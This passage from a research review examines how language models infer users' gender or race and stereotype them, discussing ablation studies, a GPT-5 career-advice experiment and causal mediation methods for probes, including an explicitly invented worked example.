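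The strongest features for race responded to formal and technical language rather than to demographic terms. Shan and Mueller suggest that such language stands in for stereotypes about competence. But removing these features might also have made the model less certain about professions in general, which would bring its labels closer to an even split and could explain the reduction for race. The effects of such deletions can be hard to predict. In the education task, removing the attribution features made the model answer "Bachelor's" for many professions and raised the divergence from US labour statistics by 75.5%, while removing the correlated features lowered it by about 31%.

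None of these prompts contains a user, so the study cannot show that a chatbot treats the people it talks to this way. It does show why researchers should not rely on a probe alone to test whether an intervention worked. If recognition and stereotyping are partly separate, a probe could still detect a user's race after the researcher has removed its effect on the answers, or fail to detect it while a stereotype remains elsewhere in the model.

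Small ablations are especially likely to miss an effect. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports zeroing features one at a time and measuring the likelihood of stereotyped sentences. The average reduction was between 0.01% and 0.03%, and 41% to 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely. The text gives a maximum reduction of 2.38%, but the table lists none above 0.71%. Either way, no single feature had a large effect, but the model could still use the group through hundreds of features that each contribute a little. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues reversed the activations of selected race-related neurons, some biased predictions changed but much of the bias remained.

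### A hobby in the chatbot's memory

Outside researchers cannot access the activations of commercial models such as GPT-5, so they can change only the input. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this in an experiment on career advice. They imitated a chatbot's memory with a line in the system prompt about which sport the user did. The user then asked which of two jobs would suit them, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. The experiment used 200 such pairs, with five repetitions each.

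GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases when the user's sport was associated with men and in 62.5% when it was associated with women, a gap of about 20 percentage points. But the chart's description calls these figures shares of "stereotypical" recommendations, so the 62.5% could instead be how often users with female-associated sports were recommended female-stereotyped jobs. The gap would then be about 45 points. Either way, the sport changed the advice. When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more context.

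Bouchaud and Ramaciotti interpret this as the model acting on a gender it has inferred, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from other explanations that would also produce a gap between the two groups of sports. GPT-5 might infer from boxing that the user is a man and recommend a man's job. It might instead connect boxing with strength and recommend physical work without inferring gender, or it might infer the user's class or age.

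The researchers also gave GPT-OSS a first name as the memory and asked it to recommend a sport. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. First names don't describe strength or interests, so this result is harder to explain without gender. But the model may still associate the words "Emily" and "dance" directly, and the experiment used only ten names.

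Including both the user's gender and the sport in the memory, in every combination, would help even with a closed model. If boxing affects the advice mainly by suggesting that the user is a man, it should have little effect once the memory states the user's gender. If the gap between boxing and softball stayed at 20 points among users recorded as women, most of the effect would have some other cause.

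*DAIQ* (2025), an audit of demographic inferences from questions, looks for the same kind of influence by comparing answers. It reports that when a question didn't state the user's gender, three models' answers were slightly closer to those they gave when told the gender they would have guessed, which it interprets as silent personalisation. But if someone asks about make-up, a standard answer may already assume a woman because most text on the subject does. Adding "I'm a woman" would then change little, whether or not the model had inferred anything about this user.

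### How much of a cue's effect passes through the probe

A researcher with access to the activations can measure the routes separately. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes causal mediation analysis as a way to measure how a change affects an outcome through intermediate variables, called mediators. Its mediators are parts of the network, such as attention heads and neurons. For a user attribute, the mediator would be the probe's coordinate, $c = \hat{v}\cdot h$, which measures how far the activations lie along the probe's direction.

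Suppose GPT-OSS has to choose between "engineer" and "nurse" for a user who either boxes or plays softball. To hold the gender coordinate fixed, the researcher replaces it with the value from the other conversation,

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{other}} - \hat{v}\cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

and leaves everything else unchanged. The probabilities of "engineer" in this table are invented.

| Sport in the conversation | Gender coordinate from boxing | Gender coordinate from softball |
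|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Softball | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The total effect of the sport compares the two unaltered conversations: 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. With the coordinate held at its softball value, changing the sport still raises the probability by 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14. The remaining 0.06 passes through the coordinate, so the share mediated is

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.14}{0.20} = 0.30$$

or 30%. The opposite swap, which puts the boxing coordinate into the softball conversation, raises the probability by only 0.03, or 15% of the total. The two shares differ because the coordinate matters more when the rest of the conversation is about boxing. A researcher should report both, along with the same calculation for random directions and for a direction that encodes the topic.

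This calculation would separate the topic's direct effect on the advice from its effect through an inference about the user. Regressions on real conversations can only measure the two together. However, a share of 30% might still reflect a direction for masculine words rather than for a masculine user, and a share near zero would not rule out a user model, because the probe's direction may capture only part of that model.

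Yan and colleagues come closest to this test with activation patching. They ran the neutral conversation, replaced the whole vector at the last token of one layer with the vector from the cued conversation, and checked how near the probabilities for the next word came to those of the cued conversation. Their measure is

$$\text{NIE} = 1 - \frac{D(p_{\text{patched}},\,p_{\text{cued}})}{D(p_{\text{cued}},\,p_{\text{neutral}}) + 0.005}$$

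limited to values between 0 and 1, where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A value of 1 means that the swap reproduced the cue's full effect.

Researchers have ranked layers by the effect of swapping the vector at the last token. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the effect passes through an attribute. The vector contains everything the model has gathered from the conversation for predicting the next word, including the theme, the tone and the names of films. At the final layer, swapping it must reproduce the cued prediction exactly, whatever the cue was. To learn about age or gender, a researcher has to swap only the part of the vector that encodes that attribute.

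Narrower swaps can mislead in another way. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping one direction changes the output although the model does not normally use that direction. Suppose one activation, $a$, is −1 for homework conversations and +1 for retirement conversations, but no later layer reads it. Another, $b$, would make the chatbot write for pensioners, but it is 0 in both kinds of conversation. The direction halfway between them,

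$$\hat{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(a + b)$$

separates the two kinds of conversation. Swapping the coordinate along $\hat{v}$ from a retirement conversation into a homework conversation raises both activations by 1. Now $b$ is 1 and the chatbot writes for pensioners. The swap seems to have found the route from topic to answer, but an ordinary retirement conversation never activates $b$.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because sensible explanations also meet it. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in real models to how that group trained and evaluated its directions. The two groups disagree about how often real models behave like this and whether such cases should be called illusions, but the arithmetic above holds either way.

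The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search favors directions that include $b$. A difference between averages, which Yan and colleagues used, cannot include $b$ in this example, because $b$ has the same value in both kinds of conversation. Researchers can also test the parts of a direction separately. Here, swapping $a$ alone would not change the answer, and swapping $b$ alone would not change the activations.
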